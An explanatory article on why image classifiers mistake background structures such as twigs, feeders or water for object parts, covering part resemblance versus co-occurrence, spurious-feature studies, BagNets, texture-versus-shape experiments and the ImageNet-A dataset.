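# Background structures mistaken for object parts in image classifiers

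## What the error is and how it differs from similar errors

Image classifiers assign a photograph to one category from a fixed list. They make some mistakes because a structure beside or behind the main object looks like part of something else, and they choose the category for that other thing. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe a case they noticed while looking through tens of thousands of photographs that had fooled a classifier. They observed that a classifier may mistake thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged arachnid that looks in a photograph like a small dark body with fine lines spreading out from it. A spray of bare twigs can look much the same. The researchers based this observation on an example image and their general impression, and did not count such cases.

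### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

A digital photograph reaches the classifier as numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes about 150,000 of them. The classifiers in question are neural networks, which transform these numbers through a series of layers whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Carter (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, describes a network of about ten layers, each made of hundreds of neurons. One neuron might respond to a dog's ear, and another in an earlier layer to a high-contrast vertical line. The last layer before the output holds the penultimate features, a list of numbers from which the network computes one raw score for each class. That raw score is the class's logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits *f* into probabilities *p* that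 add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

A classifier might give a photograph of a bird on a branch a logit of 8 for the bird's class and 7 for "harvestman", with every other class far behind. Softmax turns these into about 73% for the bird and 27% for the harvestman. If some twigs in the picture add 2 to the harvestman's logit, the percentages swap and the classifier predicts "harvestman", although the bird itself hasn't changed. "Harvestman" is the competing class in this example, which means the wrong class whose score is close to or higher than the true class's score.

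Much of the research on such errors uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including "carbonara", "snorkel" and "frying pan". Each photograph has a single label, which applies to the whole picture. The pixels of the labelled object are the foreground and all the others are the background, but ordinary training doesn't give the network an outline separating the two. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that because training ties entire images to a class, background elements that appear often may also become tied to that class.

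Researchers find the regions that mattered with a heatmap, a picture that shows how much each part of the image contributed to a class score. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, use one of many methods to make heatmaps for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They group similar patches of the image, block one group at a time from the network's computation, and record how far the score drops. A large drop means that the group mattered. If the twigs light up on a heatmap for "harvestman", they contributed to that answer, but the heatmap doesn't show why.

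### Two reasons why a twig can count

A classifier may treat a twig as evidence for a class because the twig looks like part of that class's object. The network has learned to treat thin, jointed, dark lines as evidence of a harvestman's legs, and a twig has these features too. Part resemblance of this kind can occur even if no training photographs of harvestmen contain twigs.

The other possibility is co-occurrence. Birds perch, so photographs of birds contain twigs, and a network trained on whole images can learn to treat twigs as evidence for a bird even if no part of a bird looks like a twig. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) mentions twigs as a feature that bird classes share. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird cut-outs pasted onto land or water scenes.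 Its program searches for words whose generated pictures score highly for a class, and the words it found for landbirds included "branch".

The clearest experimental case of part resemblance involves a baseball. In a longer article with the same title as Carter's, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) compared what InceptionV1, an older network, uses to identify "grey whale" and "great white shark". One detector for the shark seemed to respond both to the red stitching of a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger ball it became "baseball". Few photographs of sharks can contain baseballs, so co-occurrence is an unlikely explanation. In a contrasting case from the same article, noodles counted toward "wok" over "frying pan", though no part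 of a wok looks like a noodle. The researchers suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Pasting noodles into a frying-pan picture had a weaker effect than pasting in the baseball did.

Such patches worked on more than the chosen examples. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran ten of them on 1,000 training images each, and about two in five images switched to the intended class. This figure combines both kinds of patch, so it doesn't measure the effect of resemblance alone. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come only from covering the original object.

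Carnemolla and colleagues give a pair of examples closer to the twig case, since it involves plain lines. In one network, the class "horizontal bar" (the gymnast's apparatus) often responded to straight structures, and the heatmap often fell on the edge of an unrelated object, which looks like a bar. In another network, water and waves alone could trigger "snorkel", even though water only usually surrounds a snorkel and looks nothing like one. These examples were chosen from generated pictures, so they illustrate the errors well but are poor evidence of how often they occur.

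The causes can be hard to distinguish in practice. Many training photographs of an insect that lives on shrubs will include twigs, and the insect's legs may also look like twigs. If a twig raises the classifier's score for that insect, either cause or both could be responsible.

### Spurious features and harmful ones

Neuhaus and colleagues define *C*ₖ as the set of all images that contain an object of class *k*, and *S* as the set of all images that contain some feature *s*, such as a bird feeder. The feature is correlated with the class when it often appears with the object but also appears without it, so some images in *S* are in *C*ₖ and others are not. It becomes a spurious feature when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. It is a *harmful* spurious feature when it is enough to make the classifier predict the class in an image without the object.

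Their main example is the hummingbird feeder. In ImageNet, 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers searched large photo collections for pictures of feeders without hummingbirds that four different ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Because they kept only pictures on which all four agreed, the result shows that a feeder can be enough to produce the label, but not how often it is. Some of the pictures had bees on the feeder. The classifiers still labelled these "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class, so the feeder affected the label more than the bees did.

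A spurious feature is not always harmful. People also use surroundings to become more certain of what they see, as Neuhaus and colleagues point out. A twig that slightly raises the score for a bird already in the picture does no damage, but it becomes a problem when its contribution decides the classifier's answer.

Their definition is based on co-occurrence, so it does not quite fit a pure case of part resemblance. If harvestmen hardly ever appeared with twigs in training, twigs would not be a correlated feature of "harvestman", yet they could still trigger the class by themselves. A slightly wider definition covers both co-occurrence and resemblance by calling a feature spurious if the classifier uses it for a class but it is not part of that class's object. The test for harm stays the same, because it establishes that the feature is enough to trigger the class, whatever the reason.

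A classifier may treat a feeder as evidence of a hummingbird for more than one reason. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and when Neuhaus and colleagues searched for pictures that strongly activated the feeder component, many of the results showed red flowers and no feeder. The feeder, which does not look like part of the bird, may therefore count partly because it appears with hummingbirds and partly because it looks like flowers, which also appear with them.

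### Errors with other causes

Three other mistakes can produce the same symptom, a wrong label on a photograph with a busy background.

The picture may contain a second object that is itself an ImageNet class. In one photograph that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the heatmap for CLIP's wrong answer lay on a squirrel instead of the labelled object. If a classifier answers "fox squirrel" to such a picture, it has named an object that is present, and the answer counts as an error only because ImageNet allows one label. An extra object can instead be a co-occurring cue for a different answer. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that models tend to focus on the person in several sports classes. If the model then names a piece of sports equipment, the person has served as such a cue.

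The label may be wrong. If an annotator mistook a harvestman for a barn spider, a classifier that correctly answers "harvestman" is marked wrong. A related problem is that the list of classes contains both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and studying backgrounds will not explain why a network confuses the two.

A classifier can also confuse two species that look alike. Many hoverflies, for example, have the yellow and black bands of a wasp. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026), a classifier labelled 334 of 6,000 hoverflies as wasps, and 92 of 1,018 wasps as hoverflies. Resemblance probably explains these errors too, but here one whole animal resembles another, and the misleading pixels belong to the foreground.

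Published lists of error types cover the last three errors better than they cover twigs mistaken for object parts. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) has separate categories for overlapping classes, images with several valid labels and fine-grained confusions, but only one for spurious correlations. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) divides its spurious correlations a little further. One subtype is over-reliance on context, where surrounding cues correlate with the predicted class but that class is absent from the image. The squirrel example doesn't fit this subtype because the predicted class is present. A twig mistaken for a leg would presumably fall into the same category as water that leads a classifier to predict a snorkel.

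*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does separate the two, in a set of questions for models that take in both images and text. It lists a person walking with ski poles whom the model describes as skiing under object co-occurrence, and a mannequin that the model mistakes for a real person under visual resemblance. Its resemblance cases are closer to the hoverfly than to the twig, though, because the mannequin looks like a whole person.

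### Why the cause matters

Accuracy cannot show which of these errors has occurred. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this on CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an "easy" set and a "hard" set meant to expose reliance on usual backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set wrong, yet the share the researchers could trace to the background was nearly the same in both, 6.23% and 7.26%. In most of the failures, CLIP confused similar animals. For example, it labelled a jaguar as a cheetah while the heatmap lay on the animal itself. Treating the drop in accuracy as a background problem would therefore have led to the wrong fix.

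| Cause | A suitable test | A suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Part resemblance | Put other things of the same shape in the twig's place | Train on photographs that contain the shape without the object |
| Co-occurrence | Count the twigs in the class's training photographs; classify twigs without the object | Train on photographs that break the usual pairing |
| Second object | List every ImageNet class in the picture | Accept more than one answer |
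| Wrong label | Ask a person who knows the subject to check it | Correct the label |
| Look-alike species | See whether the heatmap lies on the animal | Add detailed photographs of both species |

A first step is to establish that the background causes the error. *Noise or Signal* (2020) attributes an error to the background only if the classifier gets the foreground right when it stands alone but gives the same wrong answer for the full image and for the background alone. Yang and colleagues generate pictures with and without the suspect feature and compare accuracy on the two sets. Either procedure can show that twigs in the background led to a wrong "harvestman" label. To test whether the twigs' shape is responsible, one would have to replace them with wires or cracks in a wall. If "harvestman" remains the top prediction, the lines matter more than whether they are twigs.

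The repairs differ for the same reason. Carnemolla and colleagues used words such as "branch" and "water" to find training images in which bird and background conflict, then retrained a classifier with a method that gives extra weight to the groups the classifier handles worst. Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% with ordinary training. The retraining addresses co-occurrence directly by breaking the link between bird and scene. SpuFix, a method from Neuhaus and colleagues, requires no retraining and removes the spurious component's positive contribution from the class's logit.

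Both groups tested their repairs on features that appear in the class's own training photographs. Part resemblance may be harder to treat. If one detector responds to both legs and twigs, as one seemed to do with stitching and teeth, then cutting its contribution would also remove real evidence for the harvestman. The network would need to learn to distinguish legs from twigs more finely, which rebalancing the backgrounds does not by itself teach it to do.

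## How a twig can add to the score of an insect class

Many of the classifiers in the examples so far are convolutional networks, in which small detectors respond to patterns at each place in the picture. The network averages each detector's responses over the whole picture, and a weighted sum of these averages gives each class its logit, or score. A twig that triggers a detector for insect legs can therefore add to an insect class's logit just as a leg would.

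### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer holds a set of small grids of weights, often three by three. It slides each grid over the picture, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. In an invented example, one row of a grid has weights of 1, −2 and 1. The sum is 9 − 2 + 9 = 16 over a thin dark line on a light surface, where the brightness values are 9, 1 and 9. It is 0 over an even surface (9, 9, 9) and 8 over the edge of a broad dark shape (9, 1, 1). This row responds most to thin dark lines, so an insect's leg, a twig and a crack in a wall could all give it a value of 16.

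Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, so their detectors respond to combinations, such as two lines that meet at an angle. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely held account in which edges combine into parts such as wheels and windows, and these parts combine into a car.

The grid of positions gets coarser from layer to layer. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that appears in much of this research, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds 2,048 numbers, one for each detector in the last convolutional layer. The network averages each detector's responses over the 49 cells, which gives the 2,048 penultimate features, and then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Averaging and weighting are both linear operations, so their order makes no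 difference. One can therefore work out what each cell contributes and average afterwards:

*f*ₖ = *b*ₖ + (1/49) Σₚ *w*ₖ·*h*ₚ

- *f*ₖ is the logit of class *k*.
- *b*ₖ is the bias, a constant that belongs to the class and is the same for every picture.
- *p* numbers the cells from 1 to 49, and Σₚ means adding up over all of them.
- *h*ₚ is the list of 2,048 detector responses at cell *p*.
- *w*ₖ is the class's list of 2,048 weights. A positive weight makes a response count for the class, and a negative one makes it count against.
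- The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so *w*ₖ·*h*ₚ is a single number, the evidence that cell *p* supplies for class *k*.

Every cell has the same share in the average, whether it holds part of the labelled object or part of the background.

### A beetle among twigs

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier with the classes "beetle" and "mantis" receives a photograph of a beetle on a shrub. The beetle fills 4 of the 49 cells. Each of these contributes 10 to "beetle" and, because beetles also have legs, 2 to "mantis". Twigs fill another 12 cells, each of which contributes 4 to "mantis" and 0 to "beetle". The other 33 cells contribute nothing to either class, and the two biases are equal.

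The total for "beetle" is 4 × 10 = 40. The total for "mantis" is 4 × 2 + 12 × 4 = 56, so the classifier predicts "mantis". If the photographer had moved a little and only 6 cells contained twigs, the total for "mantis" would be 8 + 24 = 32, and the classifier would predict "beetle". The two classes tie at 8 twig cells, where the total for "mantis" is 8 + 32 = 40.

| Cells with twigs | Total for "beetle" | Total for "mantis" | Prediction |
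|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 8 | beetle |
| 6 | 40 | 32 | beetle |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | tie |
| 12 | 40 | 56 | mantis |

The beetle's own total stays at 40 throughout. Each twig cell supplies only 4, compared with 10 for each beetle cell, but there are three times as many twig cells. Averaging lets weak evidence from a large area outweigh strong evidence from a small one. If the classifier kept only the strongest cell for each class, "beetle" would win by 10 to 4 however many twigs there were. For the same reason, it would take more twigs to outweigh a beetle that filled more cells.

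Dividing both totals by 49 gives logits of about 0.82 for "beetle" and 1.14 for "mantis". If these were the only two classes, softmax would turn the logits into probabilities of 42% and 58%. A real network can assign a much higher probability to one class, but the calculation is the same.

Either of the two causes can produce the 4 that a twig cell supplies. Suppose one detector responds to thin jointed lines and another to bark. If a twig gives the line detector a value of 2, and the "mantis" weight for that detector is 2, the cell supplies 4. This is part resemblance, since the weight exists because mantises have thin jointed legs. If the twig instead gives the bark detector a value of 4, and the "mantis" weight for bark is 1, the cell also supplies 4. This weight probably exists because mantises often sit on shrubs in the training photographs, and it doesn't require any part of the animal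 to look like bark. Swapping the twig for a wire would separate the two cases, because a wire would still activate the line detector but not the bark detector, so the cell would supply 4 only in the first case.

### Networks that add up small patches

The BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) work almost exactly like the beetle example. They are versions of ResNet-50 with many of the three-by-three grids reduced to one by one, so each cell depends only on a square patch of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network computes evidence for every class from each patch and averages it over all patches to get the logits.

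A patch's position in the picture doesn't affect a BagNet's class scores. The name comes from "bag-of-words" methods, which classify a document by counting its words and ignoring their order. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would therefore carry more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

These networks still did well on ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture's area, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring for 87.6% of photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Geirhos and colleagues measured 70.0% for the 9-pixel version and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore give most ImageNet photographs roughly the right label from small patches, without any information about how the patches fit together.

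The BagNets' mistakes are more relevant to twigs. For several classes, Brendel and Bethge searched for the patches that supplied the most evidence, including patches from photographs of other things. The BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, so text on T-shirts and websites also counted as evidence for a book jacket. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer.

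The researchers also examined photographs that both a BagNet and VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, had misclassified. A photograph of a cleaver was classified as "granny smith", a variety of apple, because of green cucumber pieces at the top. The most predictive patches showed the edges of the cucumber, which look like the edges of an apple. A photograph of a thimble was classified as a gas mask because of patches that resemble one when viewed in isolation.

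The cucumber is the closer match to the twig because it lies outside the labelled object. The evidence came from edges of a particular shape, which suggests that the classifier responded to the cucumber's resemblance to part of an apple. Green food might also appear beside apples in the training photographs, so co-occurrence could have contributed to the error. Brendel and Bethge chose these photographs as illustrations, so the photographs don't show how often such errors happen.

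Even in a BagNet, background does not automatically count as evidence. In ten randomly chosen photographs, most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects, and eyes and legs were important for animals. The cells covering some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer, added almost nothing to the score of the predicted class. But the heatmaps showed evidence only for that class, so they do not show whether the trees raised the score of another. In the beetle example, a heatmap for "beetle" would likewise show nothing on the twigs.

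Brendel and Bethge then tested how far ordinary networks resemble BagNets. They covered scattered patches of a picture one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the sum with the change when they covered all the patches together. In a BagNet the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they were nearly equal for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between parts of the picture.

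In another test, they covered the 100 small square patches that a heatmap ranked highest and measured the probability ResNet-50 still gave its answer. The average fell to between 0.26 and 0.29 when the ranking came from a BagNet, but stayed at 0.38 or higher when it came from four methods that had full access to ResNet-50. The patches that influence a BagNet's answer therefore also influence ResNet-50's, although ResNet-50 does more than add them up.

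### Where the cell-by-cell account breaks down

In an ordinary convolutional network, each of the 49 cells draws on much of the image, far beyond its own 32-pixel square. A twig cell therefore has no fixed value such as 4. Its evidence for "mantis" might fall if there are feathers next to the twig, or rise if several twigs meet at a dark round knot that could pass for a body. The formula is still exact as arithmetic, but the number for a cell partly reflects what surrounds it. Erasing the twig and rerunning the classifier measures the twig's effect better than reading off the cells that cover it.

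This account fits vision transformers less well. These networks cut the picture into square patches, and self-attention in each layer mixes information between them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe this design as good at capturing broad context but weaker at encoding local features. A transformer classifier usually ends in a weighted sum too, but by then information about a twig may have spread to patches that contain no twig.

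The mixing could help, because a network that can tell object patches from background patches could give the background less weight. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that 25 transformers encode this difference. Using photographs with one dominant object, the researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to label each patch as object or background from a transformer's internal features. The probes worked well on all 25 networks and much less well on copies with random weights, so the networks must have learned the difference in training. For many networks, the probes still worked after the researchers filled object and background with random textures, which suggests that the features depend on shape.

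It is unclear whether such a network would treat a twig as the object or as background. The probes tended to treat a region as the object if background surrounded it on all sides, but many twigs run off the edge of the photograph. The probes also tended to treat stripes of constant thickness as the object, and of the shapes tested, these look the most like twigs. However, some simple rules based on a region's size and position did about as well as the probes on stripes, so this evidence is weak.

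A probe shows only that the information is present, and the class score may not use it. The difference was clearest in the middle layers, and networks trained to name objects generally performed worse on the random textures than the other networks. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how strongly many ImageNet classifiers depend on spurious features and found no strong advantage for transformers over convolutional networks.

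### Texture, outlines and small shapes

The beetle example depends on networks responding to thin lines, which are small shapes. For several years, a popular view was that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or elephant skin. Shape and texture are not always clearly distinct. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. By that definition, a dense spray of twigs could also be a texture.

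The experiment tested shape against texture, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The images were made with a technique that transfers the style of one picture to another. For a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. People and networks chose among 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The other three networks in the main comparison also matched texture more often than shape, by varying margins.

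The preference for texture depended on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81% of cases. The original finding became very influential, and researchers have also offered texture as an explanation for errors on unaltered photographs.

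Later work found a problem with the images, because the style transfer had put texture everywhere, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of the picture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the effect of this by making the background white and then fading the texture back in. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background. It also varied with the number of pixels that each cue covered. The effect of pixel count fits the beetle example, since a cue that fills more cells has a larger share of the average.

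Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Instead of making cues compete, they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To disrupt small shapes, they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt only the overall outline, they used a coarser 3 by 3 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.

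| | Small shapes disrupted | Overall outline disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 97% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 83% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 94% | 87% |
| A standard vision transformer | 64% | 93% | 92% |
| CLIP with a transformer | 76% | 96% | 95% |

Small shapes were the most important cue for every network in the table, and for people. ResNet-50 was especially dependent on them after basic training, but much less so after more modern training. Shuffling also leaves false edges where the pieces meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these may lower accuracy on their own, so the 28% may somewhat overstate the effect.

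Kim and colleagues rebuilt the test that sets shape against texture. They found that people often disagreed about which texture an image in the old set was supposed to show. For a new set of 6,000 images, they chose ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture, and presented each cue cleanly. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 scored 0.77 for texture on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones. Transformers trained on very large collections, from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, preferred shape. These scores come from categories picked for having one strong cue, so they might differ for the rest of ImageNet.

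*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly followed texture on images such as a car with the surface of a keyboard, while networks trained with help from language relied more on shape. This was a small test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and it used the kind of images with conflicting shape and texture that the other researchers criticise.

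On balance, the later experiments make it more plausible that a network can mistake a twig for a leg. To make this error, a network must rely on small shapes without relating them to the outline of the whole animal, and the basic ResNet-50 fits this description well. However, the experiments altered whole pictures, so they show which cues matter but not whether those cues came from the object or the background. They also provide no evidence about co-occurrence.

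### How training creates the link

Training on single labels reduces a quantity known as the loss, usually −log *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Nothing in it indicates which pixels are the object. For a network with average pooling, one can write down what a single training step does to the weights of class *k*:

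change in *w*ₖ = *η* (*t*ₖ − *p*ₖ) × (1/49) Σₚ *h*ₚ

Here *η* is a small step size, *t*ₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others, and *p*ₖ is the probability that the network currently gives to class *k*. The sum again includes all 49 cells equally. If the photograph shows a mantis on a shrub, the step adds the responses from both the mantis cells and the twig cells to the "mantis" weights. The correction that the loss sends back to the earlier layers is also the same for every cell.

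Other photographs can undo this, but often slowly. Suppose the network gives "mantis" a probability of 0.3 for the mantis photograph, so that the factor *t*ₖ − *p*ₖ is 0.7. For a beetle on the same twigs, it gives "mantis" a probability of 0.02, so the factor is −0.02. With these invented numbers, it would take 35 beetle photographs to cancel what one mantis photograph added for the twigs. A photograph that the network already classifies correctly and confidently does little to correct the weights. The correction is strong only if the training set includes photographs in which twigs bring "mantis" close to being the top prediction.

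With co-occurrence, the bark detector gets its positive "mantis" weight from the background cells of mantis photographs, so removing the twigs from those backgrounds would prevent that weight from forming. With part resemblance, the line detector gets its weight from the mantis's legs. To stop the twig from adding to the score, the network would need to train on photographs of twigs with other labels in which "mantis" scores high enough to produce a sizeable correction.

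Standard training makes the problem worse for small objects because it shows the network random crops of each photograph. A crop can leave out the object and keep the label, and then all 49 cells are background. An ice-hockey puck, for example, is tiny in most photographs and sometimes invisible, while the players and the edge of the rink fill the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues tested a strong classifier on 75 pictures that contained these surroundings but no puck, and it labelled every one "puck". They had selected the pictures partly because at least two of four other classifiers did the same, so the 100% is not a typical error rate. Still, they conclude that the network never learned the puck at all.

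Brendel and Bethge found a similar case in the class "tench", a large fish. The BagNets often identified it from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. A finger doesn't look like part of a fish, so co-occurrence explains this case better than resemblance.

More classes can partly make up for the single label. A larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, which are spurious features for "flagpole" and "hummingbird" in the standard version. Neuhaus and colleagues found that classifiers trained first on the larger version relied less on spurious features, but were far from free of them. The improvement may follow from the correction formula, since when "flag" is a class of its own, the label on a photograph of a flag without a pole pushes the "flagpole" weights down.

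### Class extension and shared features

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two patterns in which a spurious feature does harm. In one, called a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts a class for pictures that contain the feature but not the object. The hummingbird feeder is one example. They also found that graffiti led to "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves led to "koala", in one case with a grasshopper sitting in the leaves.

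This pattern can leave test accuracy unchanged, because the test photographs come from the same kind of collection as the training photographs. In ImageNet's training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in photographs labelled "hummingbird", so no photograph of an empty feeder lowers the "hummingbird" weights during training. If the test set is similar, the feeder always helps the classifier, and people will notice the error only when they use the classifier on other pictures.

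In the other pattern, a *spurious shared feature*, two classes appear with the same feature, but one does so more often. For example, both fireboats and fountains spray water. ImageNet has more training photographs with water jets for "fireboat" than for "fountain", so the classifier associates jets with "fireboat" and gives that label to many fountains with jets. A jet can also fill a large part of a picture, which would increase its share of the average. Mislabeling fountains lowers accuracy on that class, so an ordinary test can reveal these errors.

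The patterns can occur together. Labeling an empty feeder "hummingbird" is a class extension. If the classifier gives the same label to a bee on a feeder, a shared feature is also involved, because bees and hummingbirds both appear with the flowers that the feeder imitates.

Both patterns could apply to the beetle. If beetles and mantises both sit on twigs in the training photographs, but mantises do so more often, twigs are a shared feature and the classifier may label a beetle on a shrub "mantis". Without the beetle, the 12 twig cells would still add 48 to the "mantis" score and 0 to the "beetle" score. If no other class scored higher, the classifier would label the bare shrub "mantis", which would be a class extension.

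Neuhaus and colleagues found a real case among birds. They split the logit of "indigo bunting", a small blue songbird, into components, one of which represented twigs. Bird classes share this feature, so different classifiers may associate a bare twig with different birds. Some features did fool four classifiers at once, which the researchers blame mainly on the choice of training photographs and less on how the networks were trained.

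That explanation covers twigs that often appear alongside the insect, but a twig that adds to the score only because it looks like a leg could produce the same two kinds of wrong label. The researchers' list of classes with a harmful spurious feature includes "walking stick", ImageNet's name for the stick insect. Both causes could affect this class, since the whole animal looks like a twig and lives among twigs.

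## Wrong predictions on unaltered photographs

The photograph that a classifier labeled a harvestman belongs to ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 ordinary pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues collected because classifiers get them wrong. Unlike in the picture of the whale with a baseball, nothing was pasted into these pictures. The researchers call them natural adversarial examples, after the images that attackers alter to fool a network. The researchers wanted a harder test than ImageNet's photographs, which tend to be simple, clear close-ups, often with a familiar background that helps the classifier label them correctly.

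### How the researchers chose the photographs

They first picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion among them would be a serious mistake. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle reveals more about a classifier's faults than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They left out classes that often serve as backdrops, such as "valley", and groups that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". The 200 include "harvestman", "ladybug", "mantis" and "walking stick".

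The selection then took four steps:

1. The researchers downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website with millions of animal pictures that its users have labelled. They relied on these users' labels and tags to find the right classes.
2. Two ResNet-50 classifiers each classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network got even one crop right, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
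3. They limited each confusion to 15 photographs. Without this limit, a few common confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, would have taken up much of the set.
4. Graduate students picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. They had memorised the class list for this purpose, and the work took several months.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for dragonflies at every step.

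| Step | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Removal of those the classifiers got right | 8,925 |
| Limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

About one in a thousand downloaded photographs reached the final set, although the researchers say they could have picked hundreds more with more time. The mistakes were varied, since with at most 15 photographs per confusion, 1,452 photographs must involve at least 97 different wrong classes.

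Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports much lower accuracies for convolutional networks on ImageNet-A: 2.16% for DenseNet-121 and 2.17% for a ResNet-50, neither of which was used to select the photographs, and 2.63% for VGG-16. Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%.

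Networks with designs different from the two used to filter the photographs also failed on them, so the errors are not just quirks of those two networks. This would be expected if the errors came largely from the training photographs that all these networks share. Newer models score much higher, and a later section covers their results.

### Sorting the failures by cause

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the errors with six of the photographs, each printed beside a heatmap. The classifier labeled a grasshopper as a sundial, a ladybug as a harvestman, one dragonfly as a sea lion, and another as a banana. It labeled one picture of a swimming alligator as a hummingbird and another as an obelisk.

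The photograph misclassified as a harvestman shows a ladybug. The researchers attribute the error to thin radiating lines, but they don't say what the lines are or whether they are on the insect or behind it. The lines are most likely part of the surroundings, because a ladybug is a round beetle with short legs and the researchers warn in the caption that classifiers may use misleading background cues. If so, this is the closest published match to a twig mistaken for a leg, although the lines could also be grass, plant stems or threads.

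Hendrycks and colleagues call this failure overgeneralisation, meaning that the network applies a visual concept too widely. They suggest that the network labelled the grasshopper a sundial because it confuses metal with sundials. The metal presumably lies beside the insect, and it resembles a sundial more in material than in shape. They also report that networks extend "tricycle" to bicycles and circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators. A circle resembles a tricycle's wheel, whereas a bicycle more or less resembles a whole tricycle, and a calculator a whole digital clock. The bicycle and calculator confusions are therefore more like the hoverfly and wasp example than the twig example.

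The researchers blame another group of errors on things that often appear in the background of a class's training photographs. Their examples are leaf-covered branches for the white-headed capuchin monkey, feeders for hummingbirds, wood for nails, snow for shovels and dumpsters for garbage trucks.

| Structure | Class it counts for | More likely cause | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin radiating lines | Harvestman | Part resemblance | Training photographs of harvestmen may often show grass or stems |
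| Metal | Sundial | Part resemblance | The likeness is one of material, not shape |
| Circles | Tricycle | Part resemblance | Some of the circles may be real wheels |
| Leaf-covered branches | Capuchin monkey | Co-occurrence | A branch might pass for a tail or an arm |
| Feeders | Hummingbird | Co-occurrence | Feeders imitate flowers, which also appear with the birds |
| Wood | Nail | Co-occurrence | None obvious |
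| Snow | Shovel | Co-occurrence | None obvious |
| Dumpsters | Garbage truck | Co-occurrence | Both are large metal containers |

Capuchins spend much of their time in trees, so photographs of them usually include leaves, even though leaves don't look like any part of a monkey. A shrub with both leafy and bare branches could raise the capuchin score because of its leaves and the harvestman score because of the shape of its twigs.

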